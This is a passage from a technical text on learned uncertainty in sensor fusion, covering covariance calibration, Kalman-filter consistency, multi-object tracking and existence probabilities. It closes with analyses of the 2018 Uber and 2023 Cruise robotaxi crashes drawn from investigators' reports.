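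The predicted variance also includes any bias, but this can mislead a filter. Suppose a network places every van 2 m too far away, with random noise of 1 m. The loss is lowest at σ² = 2² + 1² = 5 m², which is the correct mean squared error for a single reading. But averaging does not remove the 2 m bias, so a filter that treats the readings as independent still becomes overconfident. Rare gross errors cause a different problem. If 1% of boxes are 30 m off and the rest have errors of 1 m, with nothing in the image to distinguish them, the best single Gaussian has σ = 3.2 m. That is too large for 99% of the boxes and far too small for the others.

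The loss can also weaken the training of the estimate. Its slope with respect to x̂ is (x̂ − x)/σ², so for the same error, an example with σ = 10 m has a hundredth of the influence of one with σ = 1 m. The network can lower its loss on difficult images by raising the variance instead of improving the estimate. A common precaution is to train the estimate first, freeze it, and then train the variance.

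A network learns to predict its uncertainty from its errors on the training data, which are usually smaller than its errors on new data. Fei, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *MAC-I²* that their predicted covariances for an IMU tended to be overconfident on recordings the network had not seen. They therefore split the training data in two and trained the whole network on one part. They then froze everything except the uncertainty outputs and trained those on the other part, so that the network learned its variances from errors on unfamiliar recordings. This corrects for overfitting, but the held-out recordings still came from the same sensor and the same rooms.

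### Ensembles and recalibration

The variance from the likelihood loss describes only noise uncertainty. Comparing several separately trained networks, called an ensemble, adds model uncertainty. Suppose five networks each predict a standard deviation of 3 m:

| Object | Five estimates of its distance | Average predicted variance | Variance between networks | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
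| Saloon car | 49, 50, 50, 50, 51 m | 9 m² | 0.4 m² | 3.1 m |
| Overturned lorry | 38, 45, 52, 60, 70 m | 9 m² | 125.6 m² | 11.6 m |

An ensemble cannot reveal a gap in the training data that all its networks share. If all five learned from drives with hardly any lorries, they may place an upright lorry at about 50 m when it is 69 m away, and the total standard deviation stays at 3.1 m. Five networks also take five times as much computation as one. Monte Carlo dropout saves memory because it needs only one set of weights, but it saves little time because it runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

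Recalibration adjusts a network's uncertainty estimates without retraining it. Engineers compare the trained network's outputs with the true values on a separate validation set and fit a correction. For confidence scores, temperature scaling divides the raw output by a constant before converting it to a probability. With a constant of 2, a raw output of 3 gives a score of 0.82 instead of 0.95. Platt scaling also adds an offset, and isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases. For variances, the simplest correction multiplies them all by the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance, (x̂ − x)²/σ². If the network outputs σ = 0.2 m and the real errors have a standard deviation of 1 m, this factor is 25.

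Recalibrating a network's σ with a single factor for all conditions can make it right on average but wrong in each condition. Suppose half of the validation images show clear weather, with real errors of 0.5 m, and half show fog, with errors of 2 m, but the network outputs the same σ for both. Recalibration sets σ to 1.46 m. The normalised squared error then averages 1 over the validation set, as it should, but 0.12 in clear weather and 1.9 in fog. The measurements would therefore be overconfident throughout a drive in fog.

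A correction fitted on a validation set may not suit the errors that arise in different conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* warns that scores can become too high or too low in a new domain, and that the error can vary with the class and size of objects and with the region of the image. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) shows that a correction can also fail when only the question changes. It recalibrated detectors to give the probability that a region of the image is free of objects. Platt scaling reduced the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 0.99 to 0.002 for regions of one size, but for other sizes the same correction was about as bad as none.

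Recalibration does not change the measurement itself, even when it succeeds. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street images in which isotonic regression improved the calibration of a detector's scores, but the boxes were still less accurate than in clear weather. A filter can account for less accurate boxes by using a larger covariance, which shifts weight to other sensors. It cannot do this for missed objects, because they produce neither a measurement nor a covariance. The paper also describes an experiment in which a detector, tested on a different image collection from the one it was trained on, erred mostly by missing objects.

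Beemelmanns and colleagues try to make the correction depend on the input. They estimate how closely the detector's internal description of an object resembles those of correctly detected training objects, and adjust the score and the box variances accordingly. By their measures, this gives better calibration than fixed corrections, both on familiar data and under shifts such as heavy rain or snow. However, their measure for box variances includes only boxes within 2 m of a real object, so a 19 m error like the lorry's would count as a false detection and not affect that measure.

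### The cost of overconfidence

Suppose a filter predicts an object's position with a standard deviation of 1 m, and a network measures it with an independent error that also has a true standard deviation of 1 m. The filter should weight the two equally. If the network outputs σ = 0.2 m instead, the Kalman gain is 1 / (1 + 0.04) = 0.96, so the filter almost entirely replaces its prediction with the network's estimate. The table also shows the effect of a σ that is too large. NEES and NIS are the normalised squares of the estimation error and the innovation, and both should average 1.

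| σ from the network | Gain | Error the filter reports | Real error | Average NEES | Average NIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.96 | 0.20 m | 0.96 m | 24 | 1.9 |
| 1 m | 0.50 | 0.71 m | 0.71 m | 1 | 1 |
| 5 m | 0.04 | 0.98 m | 0.96 m | 0.96 | 0.08 |

Setting σ to 0.2 m or to 5 m gives exactly the same accuracy. Either way, the filter makes almost no use of one of its two sources, and the real error is 36% larger than necessary. But with 5 m the filter reports its error almost correctly, whereas with 0.2 m it understates the error by a factor of nearly five. Position errors are the same in both cases, so studies that measure only trajectory accuracy don't show whether their covariances are safe to use. The NIS is also a poor guide here. It only doubles in the dangerous case, because the predicted innovation variance still includes the correct 1 m² for the prediction.

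The overconfident update also causes the filter's gate to reject accurate readings from other sensors. Suppose the next reading comes from a lidar with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. A 95% gate now accepts only readings within 0.43 m of the estimate, but the estimate is typically off by almost a metre, so the filter rejects about two thirds of these accurate lidar readings.

### Training through the estimator

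In *UNRIO*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways that recent mapping systems learn how much to trust a measurement. Some train the network through the estimator, some learn a relative confidence without units, and others predict a covariance in metric units.

A network can be trained through a Kalman filter because every step of the filter is differentiable. The network outputs covariances, the filter uses them over several time steps, and the training program compares the resulting states with the true ones. The program then applies the chain rule backwards through those steps to find how a small change in each covariance would have changed the final error. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues trained an image network this way in *Backprop KF* (2016). The method needs a record of the true states but no labels for the network's own output.

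Its drawback is that the covariance has no training target of its own, so it takes whatever value makes the estimate most accurate, even one that compensates for a mistake elsewhere. For example, a filter might assume that its prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5 m when the real value is 1 m, while the network's real error is also 1 m. The best gain is 0.5, and training can achieve it only by lowering the network's σ to 0.5 m. The estimate then has a real error of 0.71 m, the lowest possible, but the filter reports 0.35 m.

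Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Supervisory Measurement-Guided Noise Covariance Estimation*, found such a discrepancy using constant noise settings instead of a network. They simulated a vehicle with an IMU, satellite positioning and visual odometry, fitted the covariances on the first 20 seconds and tested them on the next 70. Fitting them to minimise the error in the estimated trajectory gave the most accurate trajectory during the first 20 seconds, but not during the test. It also made the satellite-positioning variances at least six times too large.

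Their own method maximises the probability of the measurements. For each time step it adds the following term, in which ν is the innovation and S its predicted covariance:

½ log det S + ½ νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

This is the same likelihood loss computed on innovations instead of errors, so it needs no true states. Since innovations reveal little about slow drift, Li and colleagues add a similar term for loop closures. The method recovered the variances for satellite positioning to within 13% and had the smallest error in the test. Comparing the variances with the true noise does check the covariances, but the check was easy because the test continued the same simulated run with the same noise. The derivation also assumes that all measurement errors are independent, which can be guaranteed in a simulation but not when the measurements come from a neural network.

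*CoCo-InEKF* (Baumgartner, Müller and colleagues, 2026) trains a network through a filter for a two-legged robot. The filter combines an IMU with the angles of the leg joints. Older filters of this kind treat a foot on the ground as stationary, which is wrong when it slips. The network takes recent sensor data and predicts a covariance for the velocity of several points on the robot. A small covariance means that the point is almost certainly at rest, and a covariance large in only one direction can represent a foot sliding that way. Training used simulated motion, and the loss was the error in the robot's velocity over 128 filter steps.

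On simulated dances, the velocity error was 0.046 m/s, compared with 0.121 m/s for a filter whose network classified each point as touching, slipping or free. Even a filter that received the true contacts from the simulator had a velocity error of 0.176 m/s, because a yes-or-no contact cannot describe partial slipping. The position error, which the loss did not include, was slightly larger than that of the filter with the classifier.

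Baumgartner and colleagues also tested consistency and found that the NEES for position, orientation and velocity together lay within its 95% bounds in 52% of time steps, against 18% using the contact classifier and 38% using the true contacts. Training for accuracy therefore also improved consistency, but the filter still fell far short of 95%. The test dances combined motions from the training set in new ways. On the real robot, the filter supported ten pirouettes and ten moonwalks without a fall, although neither motion was in the training set. Those trials tested whether the estimate was good enough for control and did not measure its covariance.

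### Relative confidences and metric covariances

MASt3R, the network that found loop closures between several robots, outputs relative confidences, which rank measurements but have no units. Suppose a network gives two distance readings, 10 m with weight 1 and 12 m with weight 4. Their weighted average is 11.6 m, whatever the unit of the weights. A radar then reads 11 m with a variance of 1 m². If the weights are inverse variances in 1/m², the fused distance is 11.5 m. If the true inverse variances are a hundred times smaller, it is 11.0 m. The weights alone do not determine which is correct. Relative confidences are adequate when all measurements come from one network, but fusing them with another sensor requires a scale factor that converts them to inverse variances.

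A covariance in metric units gives the scale of the error in a network's output. *TLIO*, an early example, uses a network that outputs a covariance with each estimate of a walker's movement. *MAC-VO* (2025) estimates a covariance in metric units for each point it matches between camera images.

Huang and colleagues built UNRIO in two versions, which allows a direct comparison. Both estimate a platform's velocity from raw radar signals and combine it with IMU data in a factor graph that covers the last three seconds. The velocity version outputs the velocity and a variance in (m/s)² for each axis. The Doppler version outputs a speed of approach for every direction in the radar's view and fits one velocity to all of them. It has no variance for these speeds, so it uses the network's depth variance instead, giving more weight to directions where that variance is lower. Huang and colleagues describe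 the resulting covariance as correct only up to an unknown scale.

The network trained in three stages: first on depth from lidar, then on velocity or speed of approach, and finally on the likelihood loss with everything but the uncertainty outputs frozen. To find out whether the predicted uncertainty helped, Huang and colleagues replaced it with constants. They counted the recordings on which each alternative had the smaller error over 10 m of travel:

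| Version | Constant used for comparison | IQ1M: predicted covariance better | ColoRadar: predicted covariance better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | average of the predicted covariances | 22 of 23 | 5 of 10 |
| Velocity | measured from real errors | 18 of 23 | 7 of 10 |
| Doppler | average of the predicted covariances | 10 of 23 | 1 of 10 |
| Doppler | measured from real errors | 14 of 23 | 1 of 10 |

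The first row isolates the effect of variation between frames, since both alternatives have the same average covariance. That variation clearly helped on the IQ1M recordings. The borrowed depth variance did not help, and its missing scale was not the only problem. When Huang and colleagues used it only to rank directions within a frame, which requires no scale, it beat equal weights on just 5 of 23 recordings. They suggest that a moving object can have a very certain depth and still give a misleading speed. A confidence estimate for one quantity may be a poor guide to the reliability of another, even if both come from the same network.

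As a complete system, the velocity version had an average error of 0.33 m per 10 m on IQ1M, compared with 0.78 m for a classical method that extracts individual radar echoes and uses the same factor graph. Part of its advantage comes from the network having learned to resolve ambiguous speeds using the rest of the signal, rather than from covariances. In the ColoRadar recordings, the radar cannot distinguish speeds that differ by 5 m/s, so 4 m/s looks like −1 m/s. On two longboard rides that mostly exceeded the radar's speed range, the classical method's path was off by 102 m and 146 m, and UNRIO's by 1.3 m and 6.5 m. If the network had not resolved the ambiguity, its readings would have had a large bias, which no choice of variance can remove.

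Huang and colleagues measured only trajectory error, so their results do not show whether a predicted error of 0.1 m/s matches a real error of 0.1 m/s. They tested on IQ1M in environments that were not in the training data. For ColoRadar, they trained the network further on earlier runs and tested it on later runs through the same scenes. All recordings came from the same model of radar, and the tests covered only two-dimensional motion.

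### Two sensors on the same scale

*MAC-I²*, by Fei and colleagues, applies metric covariances to both a camera and an IMU. It handles the first seconds of a drone's flight, when the software must work out the drone's velocity and the direction of gravity before normal tracking can start. For the camera, it takes the covariances of matched points from *MAC-VO* and adds up their information to get a covariance for the camera's motion, as a factor graph does. For the IMU, a network corrects the readings and predicts their noise. Fei and colleagues noticed that the accumulated IMU error rises steeply at the start of each short interval and slowly after that. A standard filter misses the steep rise because it starts from zero covariance, so they have the network learn the initial covariance too.

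They tested each part by replacing its covariance with the identity matrix, which assigns a variance of 1 to everything:

| Camera covariance | IMU covariance | Velocity error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity | identity | 0.021 m/s | 0.36° |
| identity | learned | 0.053 m/s | 0.24° |
| learned | identity | 0.020 m/s | 0.32° |
| learned | learned | 0.018 m/s | 0.22° |

Learning only the IMU covariance made the velocity error two and a half times larger, probably because the estimate depends on the ratio between the IMU and camera covariances. A realistic IMU variance is far below 1, so pairing it with an identity matrix for the camera gives the IMU far too much weight. Adding a well-calibrated network can therefore make an existing system worse if the other sensors' covariances are set only roughly.

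With both covariances learned, MAC-I² started successfully in 99.9% of 2.5-second segments from EuRoC, a set of indoor drone flights. The best established method that did not depend on a good initial guess of the IMU's biases succeeded in 82%. The learned IMU model did not change MAC-I²'s success rate, but it more than halved the error in the direction of gravity, from 0.89° to 0.42°. On VBR, a set of larger and busier scenes, Fei and colleagues used only the camera part, which had a success rate of 80%, compared with 56% for the best alternative.

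To check the covariances against real errors, Fei and colleagues grouped measurements by predicted uncertainty and compared the prediction with the average error in each group. The two agreed closely for both sensors, whereas an earlier IMU network was overconfident. This tests the inputs to the fusion, but they did not compute the normalised estimation error squared (NEES) of the fused result. Group averages can also hide a few very large errors. The IMU test used new flights in the same rooms as the training flights. The camera test was harder because that network had trained only on synthetic images.

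### Where the training errors come from

Likelihood training needs a true value for every measurement, and one error per measurement is a very noisy sample of its variance. When the measurement comes from a conventional algorithm, engineers can instead run the algorithm many times and calculate the covariance directly. Dolatabadi, Ayar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization*, do this for iterative closest point (ICP), a method that finds a vehicle's position by shifting and rotating a lidar scan until it fits a map. ICP needs an initial guess and can settle on a wrong position if the guess is poor or the surroundings have few features. The procedure has four steps:

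1. Take a scan whose true position is known, and build a map from neighbouring scans.
2. Start ICP from many random guesses around the true position, with a standard deviation of 1 m horizontally and 5–10° in rotation.
3. Calculate the covariance of the resulting errors.
4. Train a network to predict this covariance from the scan alone, before any matching takes place.

On KITTI, a set of recorded drives, Dolatabadi and colleagues compared a Kalman filter using the predicted covariances with one using a constant covariance equal to their average. The predicted covariances reduced position error by an average of 2% over ten drives. The reduction was 10.6% on one drive, but the median was only 0.7%, and on another drive the error rose slightly. A constant covariance evidently worked nearly as well on most of these drives.

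The covariances also depend on the random guesses in the second step. A filter that is tracking well starts ICP much less than 1 m from the true position, so its real errors will probably be smaller than the network predicts. The procedure also measures errors from the true position rather than from their average, so a scan that always settles 0.5 m too far forward gets a variance of at least 0.25 m², with no indication that the error is a bias. Dolatabadi and colleagues compared the predicted covariances with the calculated ones, but did not test whether the filter's final uncertainty was consistent. They trained on the first 70% of each drive and tested on the rest, so the test data came from the same kind of streets and the same lidar as the training data.

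A system can also estimate covariances while it runs, without true positions or a neural network. The camera-and-IMU system in *Statistical Uncertainty Learning for Robust Visual-Inertial State Estimation* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) estimates each landmark's position separately from every image that contains it, then uses the scatter of these estimates as the landmark's covariance in the next round of optimisation. Compared with weighting all landmarks equally, this reduced the error between successive frames by an average of 21% for translation and 32% for rotation over the 11 EuRoC flights.

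This method adapts to the current surroundings, so it avoids a gap between training and test scenes. But the system calculates the scatter from its own estimated camera positions, so the scatter does not reflect an error that all of them share. Choi and colleagues measured only the error between frames and did not test consistency. On the most difficult flight, which had rapid motion and by far the largest errors, the learned covariances increased the translation error by 8%.

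## Tracking moving objects with a learned detector

A covariance describes how far off a detection may be, but not which object it belongs to or whether there is an object at all. In traffic, the number of objects is unknown and keeps changing, and detectors miss some objects and report others that do not exist. Multi-object tracking handles these problems while estimating where each object is and how fast it moves. For each object, it outputs a track, which consists of an estimated state with its covariance, usually a class such as "pedestrian", and a history of past positions.

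### One cycle of a tracker

Most systems track by detection, matching the boxes from a neural detector to existing tracks, as *CDKF-Track* (2026) describes. A typical cycle has six steps:

1. Predict the present position of every tracked object, for example by assuming constant velocity.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance between each prediction and each detection, and rule out pairs that fail the gate.
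3. Choose which of the remaining pairs to accept.
4. Correct each matched track with its detection.
5. Start a provisional track for every leftover detection, and confirm it after, say, three detections in five frames.
6. Delete tracks that have gone too long without a detection.

The simplest rule for the third step is to pair the closest track and detection first, then the next closest. Suppose the tracker predicts pedestrian A at 0 m and pedestrian B at 2 m along a line across the road, each with an innovation standard deviation of 1 m, and the detector reports people at 1.2 m and 3.5 m. The closest pair is B and the detection at 1.2 m. The other detection is 3.5 m from A and fails the gate, so A gets no update and the tracker starts a third track for the detection at 3.5 m, which is really B. Global nearest-neighbour matching minimises the total squared distance instead. Pairing A with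 1.2 m and B with 3.5 m gives 1.2² + 1.5² = 3.7, against 0.8² + 3.5² = 12.9 for the other pairing. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best set of pairs without trying every combination.

Either rule commits the tracker to one pairing, and the filter's covariance is then equally small whether that pairing is right or wrong. Suppose the two pedestrians move closer together, with predictions at 0 and 1 m and detections at 0.4 and 0.8 m. If we ignore missed detections and false alarms, the pairing that matches each prediction to its nearest detection has a probability of only 60%, and the crossed pairing has 40%.

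Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) corrects each track with a weighted average of the detections in its gate. For A this average is 0.6 · 0.4 + 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.56 m, and for B it is 0.64 m. JPDA also enlarges both covariances to account for uncertainty about which detection belongs to which track. Its weakness is that the tracks of two people walking side by side can merge, because their averages nearly coincide, as they do here.

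Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps both pairings, each with its own set of tracks, and postpones the choice. The pairings imply different velocities, so later frames usually fit one of them better. If the next frame is ten times as probable under the crossed pairing, the probability of that pairing rises from 40% to 87%. Two possibilities per frame produce 1,024 hypotheses after ten frames. To limit computation, the tracker has to drop the improbable ones and merge those that are nearly alike.

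### Filters and learned trackers compared

Neural networks can also take over the matching and the prediction of motion. In *Bayesian Multiobject Tracking With Neural-Enhanced Motion and Measurement Models*, Wei, Liang and Meyer (2025) note that model-based trackers usually assume that objects move independently, and have no good statistical model of shape. The independence assumption is false for cars in a queue. They add that learned trackers can pick up interactions and shape from data, but need many labelled examples, and that most don't report how uncertain their estimates are. Wei and colleagues keep the Bayesian tracker and use a network to adjust parts of it. The network predicts motion from an object's past and its neighbours, scores how well a detection's shape and size fit a track, and estimates how likely each detection is to be false.

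*Delving into Dynamic Scene Cue-Consistency for Robust 3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) compares trackers on the nuScenes test drives. All the trackers received boxes from the same detector, so their scores differ only because of the tracking. They were scored by AMOTA, which combines missed objects, false tracks and swapped identities, averaged over a range of detection thresholds. The paper's learned tracker, DSC-Track, scored 70.3%, ahead of the learned tracker 3DMOTFormer with 68.2% and of filter-based trackers such as SimpleTrack and Immortal-Tracker. Among trackers that also use objects' appearance, ShaSTA scored highest with 69.6%. That group included NEBP, an earlier Bayesian tracker by Liang and Meyer that uses a network to help with matching, so the fully learned DSC-Track led this hybrid by at least 0.7 points.

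Like trajectory error, AMOTA ignores covariances. In *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking*, Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025) criticise MOTChallenge, a benchmark for tracking pedestrians in video, for the same omission. They add that many trackers that supposedly use a Kalman filter produce covariances that do not reflect the real errors.

Learned and hand-written motion models can also run side by side in one filter, which weights each model by how well it predicts the measurements. *IMM-based Multiple Object Tracking using a State Prediction Neural Network* (2026) did this with radar recordings of traffic. The neural network received the highest average weight, 0.348, compared with 0.304 for constant acceleration, 0.185 for constant velocity and 0.162 for constant turning. Together, the three hand-written models received almost two thirds of the weight.

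### The probability that an object exists

Counting rules such as "delete after three misses" are crude, because a miss means little from a poor detector and a lot from a good one. *Learning Latent Fields in Multiobject Tracking* (2026) notes that conventional JPDA needs such separate rules because it assumes a known number of objects, whereas newer methods include uncertain existence in the model. Each track then carries a probability r that its object exists. After a frame without a detection, Bayes' rule changes it to:

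r′ = r (1 − P_D) / (r (1 − P_D) + (1 − r)(1 − P_F))

P_D is the probability of detecting an object that is present, and P_F is the probability that a false alarm falls into the gate when no object is present. *Histogram-Probabilistic Multi-Hypothesis Tracking with Integrated Target Existence* (2025) applies the same rule to a continuous quantity instead of a yes-or-no detection.

If a pedestrian's existence probability is r = 0.99, the odds that she exists are 99 to 1. With a detection probability of P_D = 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of P_F = 0.01, each miss multiplies those odds by (1 − P_D) / (1 − P_F) = 0.1 / 0.99, or roughly a tenth. Three misses in a row lower r to 0.91, 0.50 and then 0.09, so a tracker that deletes tracks below 0.1 drops her after 0.3 seconds at ten frames a second.

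The calculation is right if the misses are independent, in which case a detector that finds nine in ten visible people would miss the same person three times in a row only once in a thousand cases. But if she has walked behind a parked van, the detector will almost certainly miss her the second and third times too. At 1.4 m/s she needs 3.6 seconds, or 36 frames, to pass a van 5 m long. The tracker will have deleted her long before she reappears, and will have to treat her as a new object of unknown speed.

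The model can account for occlusion in two ways. If the tracker estimates the van's position, it can check whether the van blocks the line of sight to the pedestrian's predicted position and, if so, lower P_D, for example to 0.05. A miss is then likely under the model and hardly changes r. If the tracker cannot tell what is hidden, it can treat whether the pedestrian is hidden as another unknown. The last row of the table assumes that she has a 10% chance of being hidden throughout and that a hidden person produces no more detections than an empty spot.

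| Model of the misses | No miss | 1 miss | 2 misses | 3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Behind a van, P_D = 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10% chance of being hidden | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

In the last row, r levels off near 0.91 because consecutive misses are evidence of an obstruction. After three misses, there is a 99% probability that she is hidden, if she exists. With the van in the model, r is still 0.96 after all 36 frames.

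In the standard model that Krejčí and colleagues examine, the detection probability may depend on an object's own state, but the detector finds or misses each object independently of the others. Occlusion does not fit this model because it depends on where the other objects are. Designers commonly use one constant detection rate and add hand-made rules for occlusion. For a common detector on MOTChallenge videos, Krejčí and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.529, with about 1.6 false detections per frame. That rate includes people who were barely visible or fully hidden, so as a constant it is too low for a person in plain view and too high for one behind a van. At that rate, the hidden pedestrian's r would still be 0.91 after three misses but would fall to 0.06 after ten, or one second.

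Keeping hidden objects also causes problems. If the pedestrian's speed is uncertain by 0.5 m/s, her position is uncertain by 1.8 m after 3.6 seconds, and she may also have stopped or turned round. The gate widens with the covariance, so the tracker may match her to somebody else. If the tracker never deletes anything, the car will brake for people who left long ago. Bayesian trackers therefore include a survival probability, the chance that an object is still in the scene one frame later. This probability must be chosen carefully, because a value of 0.99 per frame lowers r to about 0.7 over 36 frames even without an informative miss.

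Repeated false alarms raise the existence probability r of a false track. Each detection multiplies the odds of existence by 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so if a poster of a pedestrian starts a track at r = 0.5, two more detections of the poster raise r to 0.9999.

### Uncertain classes

A detector's label can change from frame to frame, for example when a person is pushing a bicycle. A tracker can keep a probability for every class instead of adopting the latest label. Suppose the detector labels a pedestrian pushing a bicycle "pedestrian" in 40% of frames, "bicycle" in 40% and "other" in 20%, and labels a cyclist the same three ways in 10%, 80% and 10% of frames. If the pedestrian and the cyclist are equally likely at first and the labels are "bicycle", "other", "bicycle", the likelihoods are 0.4 · 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.032 for the pedestrian and 0.8 · 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.064 for the cyclist. The probability of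 a pedestrian is then one third, even though the detector never used that label.

An object's motion is also evidence of its class. If it moves sideways across the lane in a way that is five times more probable if it is a pedestrian than if it is not, the probability that it is a pedestrian rises to 71%. Labels in successive frames are not independent either, so the real probabilities should change more slowly than this. Position and velocity do not depend on the label, so a tracker can relabel an object and keep everything it has measured about the object's movement.

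### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's automated driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The final report of the US transport accident investigators, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains the software's record of her:

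| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 s | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
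| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a lane, the goal was normally to travel along that lane. An object of class "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it had no measured motion to work with. When a label lasted only a moment, the new history covered just a few tenths of a second. The sensors had followed the woman across the road for more than four seconds, but the software never predicted that she would keep crossing.

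The system misclassified her, never labelling her a pedestrian, but an object moving sideways towards the car's lane is a hazard under any label. The correct label would not have fully solved the problem, because Uber's software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their observed velocity as long as the label stayed the same. The tracker and predictor had a separate design fault: they discarded an object's history when its label changed, so the system lost its estimate of her velocity.

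Uber also limited automatic braking in emergencies to 7 m/s² and its build-up to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 m to stop, so it would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before the impact. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, with about 22 m left. It then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator, a delay Uber had added for fear of false alarms. By then, the car could not avoid a crash within the braking limits, and in that case the software was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h (39 mph).

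By the time the software recognised the emergency, the car could no longer stop in time. A rough calculation that ignores delays in the brakes suggests that braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h under the 5 m/s³ limit, and to about 37 km/h under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later. To stop in time, the car needed to brake about a second earlier, when the software was predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

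The car could have avoided the pedestrian without stopping, because slowing down would have given her time to walk clear. Volvo built the car, but its emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system drove. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three.

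After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, made crossing a possible goal for pedestrians anywhere, and kept an object's past positions when its class changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through the newer software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her crossing and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. The new version contained other changes and got the label right, so this result does not show that keeping the history would have been enough. By 2.5 seconds before impact, a retained lidar history would have covered 2.7 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.4 m/s moves almost 4 m sideways. That is clear evidence of crossing, but nobody has published how the old software would have weighed it against the typical goal of a bicycle. A list of class probabilities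 would have helped only if the software had predicted a crossing path for at least one of the classes.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

### The Cruise crash of 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

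The robotaxi had tracked the woman for 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision, but its software checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path. The software dropped her track 2.0 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and from then on it classified and tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software last classified and tracked her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact.

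The command to brake came at 0.25 seconds. It was triggered by occupied space in front of the car, which the software treated as a possible vulnerable road user, rather than by a pedestrian track. In this respect the design was safer than Uber's, which considered an unknown object only if it was directly in the car's path and then predicted that it would stay still. The robotaxi had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her at 30 km/h.

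Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided the woman. In the analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, Exponent calculates that the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane. A system that reacts only to a person in its lane would have had to react instantly. Exponent doubts that the collision was avoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its own figure, which leaves two seconds between the Nissan's impact and the last moment for braking. Koopman argues that the car had time to stop and that a person being struck in the next lane should have been enough warning.

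After the impact, the collision software used the latest track to work out which part of the car had been hit. The lidars used for this had only the woman's raised leg in view, and the track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over instead of staying put. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error prevented the software from recognising this. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the car drove on for 6 m at up to 12 km/h with the woman underneath, until a mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered a stop. One camera had her lower legs in view the whole time. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them.

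The wrong position in the track, together with the map, led to the dragging. Class probabilities would not have prevented it. Exponent rules out the unstable classification as a cause of the movement after the impact, because the collision software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian.

A memory of lost objects might have helped, though nobody has tested this on the recorded data. Koopman writes that the car behaved as if it were "forgetting" a pedestrian who had been hit a few feet away. An existence model that allowed for occlusion would have kept her existence probability high, since people do not vanish from the middle of a road. Her position would have been harder to estimate, because the Nissan hit her at 9.7 m/s and carried her for 1.7 seconds. She moved about 17 m, while a model of a walking person would have left her near the crosswalk. The covariance would have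 had to grow very quickly after the impact to include her actual position, and a track that uncertain could hardly have shown that she was under the car.

It could still have supported a simpler rule, which is to stay put after a collision while a person last seen nearby is unaccounted for. Koopman similarly recommends that the vehicle not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be under it. Cruise responded by updating the collision software of 950 vehicles. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the car would have remained stationary with the update, and estimates that without it a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. The report does not disclose whether the new software keeps a record of people it no longer detects.

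## Fusing sensors inside a neural network

A detector discards most of its evidence when it reduces an image to a list of boxes, and the tracker can use only what remains. Engineers can keep more of that evidence by merging the sensors earlier, but they then lose the separate measurements that filters rely on.

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a filter or tracker combines the resulting boxes, each with its own error model.

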